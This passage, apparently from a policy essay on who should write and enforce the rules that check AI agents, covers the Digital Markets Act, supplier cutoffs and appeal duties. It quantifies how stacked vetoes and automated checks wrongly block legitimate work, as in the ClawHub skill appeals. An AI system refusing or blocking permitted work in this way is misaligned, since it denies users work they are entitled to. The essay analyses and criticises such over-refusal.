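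Adding vetoes stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. Suppose four parties each independently catch 60% of harmful emails and wrongly refuse 2% of legitimate ones. Together they miss only 2.6% of the harmful emails (0.4⁴), but they block almost 8% of the legitimate ones (1 − 0.98⁴). The parties would probably overlook some of the same attacks, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes, so they would miss more than 2.6% of harmful emails in practice.

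Divided authority can also make outages worse, because one failed checker blocks any action that needs every party's approval. If four parties each run a checker that works 99.9% of the time, email stops for about 35 hours a year. The parties could avoid this by copying their rules into one decision point, but then they would have to trust whoever runs it to apply everyone's rules.

Combining rules is the easy part technically. Datalog lets people look for contradictions between permissions and refusals before anyone uses the rules, but neither Datalog nor FORGE's test results determine who deserves a veto. One reasonable limit on vetoes comes from another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *least privilege*, which gives each user and program only the powers its job requires. Under this principle, a party could refuse only what could harm the people it is there to protect. The employer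 could then block the leak to the criminal but would have a weak claim to block the report.

### Duties for whoever writes the rules

If one party keeps the power to write the rules, the law or a contract can still limit how it uses that power. For example, if the supplier whose gateway blocks rival mail tools, citing security, had to publish its rules and log every change, customers could find the block and the date it began. Advance notice would give them time to object or leave, and an appeal would make the supplier defend its reasons. A non-discrimination duty would require it to apply the same security test to its own mail tool.

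These duties mainly address capture. Notice also helps with lock-in and, like staged release, gives customers a chance to catch a faulty rule before it stops their agents. But attackers can also read published rules, so a supplier might publish the standard a tool must meet and keep its detection methods secret. An urgent block on a malicious tool can't wait for a notice period, and would need a review afterwards.

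In one month, the team at ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw's skills, closed more than 700 moderation cases. About 460 were appeals from developers whose skills an automated check had wrongly flagged. OpenClaw doesn't say how many skills the check flagged in total, so the error rate is unknown. Without an appeal process, hundreds of honest developers would have had no remedy that month, but someone had to spend time on every case. An appeal is worth less if whoever writes the rules also appoints the judge, as Google may do under its certification scheme for Android assistants.

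The most developed proposals for non-discrimination concern companies that sell access to AI models. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose forbidding these companies to discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, or to cut off customers for competing with them. They compare these rules to the duties governments placed on railways and telephone companies. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that lost access to Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic was promoting its own coding tool, Claude Code, at the time.

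Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) supports a ban on unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers. The ban's effect would depend heavily on which customers count as similarly situated. Anthropic also cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test its next model, and a supplier has a better reason to refuse a rival laboratory than to refuse an independent coding tool. The passages Brookings quotes from Google's and OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from developing competing models, while those from Anthropic's terms also cover competing products and services.

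Brookings doubts that such refusals will always work, because a customer who loses one model can often switch to another that is about as good. That is a fair point about models, but an agent gateway that holds a company's keys and logs is much harder to replace. Ramzanali and Wheeler also propose banning suppliers from using customers' data to build copycat products. The ban would matter even more for a gateway, because its log shows which tools customers use and how often.

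In the United States these duties would probably need a new law. As Brookings explains, the Supreme Court has held that even a monopolist may sometimes refuse to deal with its competitors, and Congress seems unlikely to act soon.

### Where gatekeeper law applies

The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes some of these duties. Bostoen and Krämer (2025) found it "surprisingly ready" in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a report for a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. They distinguish the danger that a platform shuts out other companies' agents from the danger that an agent becomes so important that its owner can steer users towards favoured products.

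The Act covers the first danger well, because a blockage is most likely in a phone's operating system, and the Commission has already designated Android and iOS. It would cover the second only if the Commission designated the agent itself. Bostoen and Krämer think the "virtual assistant" category fits best, since the Act defines it as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions". An agent designated in that category could not favour its owner's products in rankings, and its users could take their data elsewhere.

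One gap in the Act is how it counts an assistant's business users, whose number partly determines gatekeeper status. The Act counts developers who make their apps available through the assistant. An agent that visits shops' websites without any arrangement with them might have few business users by that definition, even if thousands of shops depended on it for customers. Bostoen and Krämer recommend changing the definition.

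*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper from the law-and-economics research centre ICLE, argues that the Digital Markets Act fits agents badly. Legislators based its duties on past cases against large technology companies, many of which had favoured their own products. An AI company might become a gatekeeper without having any other products to favour. ICLE adds that AI markets may not concentrate as social networks did, because people gain little from others' use of the same model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic grew despite older companies' advantages in data. Rules written now could discourage untried designs.

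ICLE also accepts that waiting could let new gatekeepers become entrenched, and that the Act can already deal with agents built into designated platforms. Its evidence of strong competition mostly covers models and the applications built on them, with less on the systems that check what agents do. The objection about timing is weaker against a duty to publish rules or give notice, because such a duty doesn't require regulators to predict which company will dominate.

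The Commission reviewed the Act in 2026 and decided that it needed no amendment for now. It remains unclear how far the Act covers the gateways that companies buy to check their own agents, since most of the duties Bostoen and Krämer describe apply to operating systems, browsers, search engines and virtual assistants. Customers can try to negotiate similar duties into their contracts. A large bank might persuade its supplier to agree to 30 days' notice of new rules, a full export of the logs and an outside arbitrator, but a ten-person firm will probably have to accept the standard terms.
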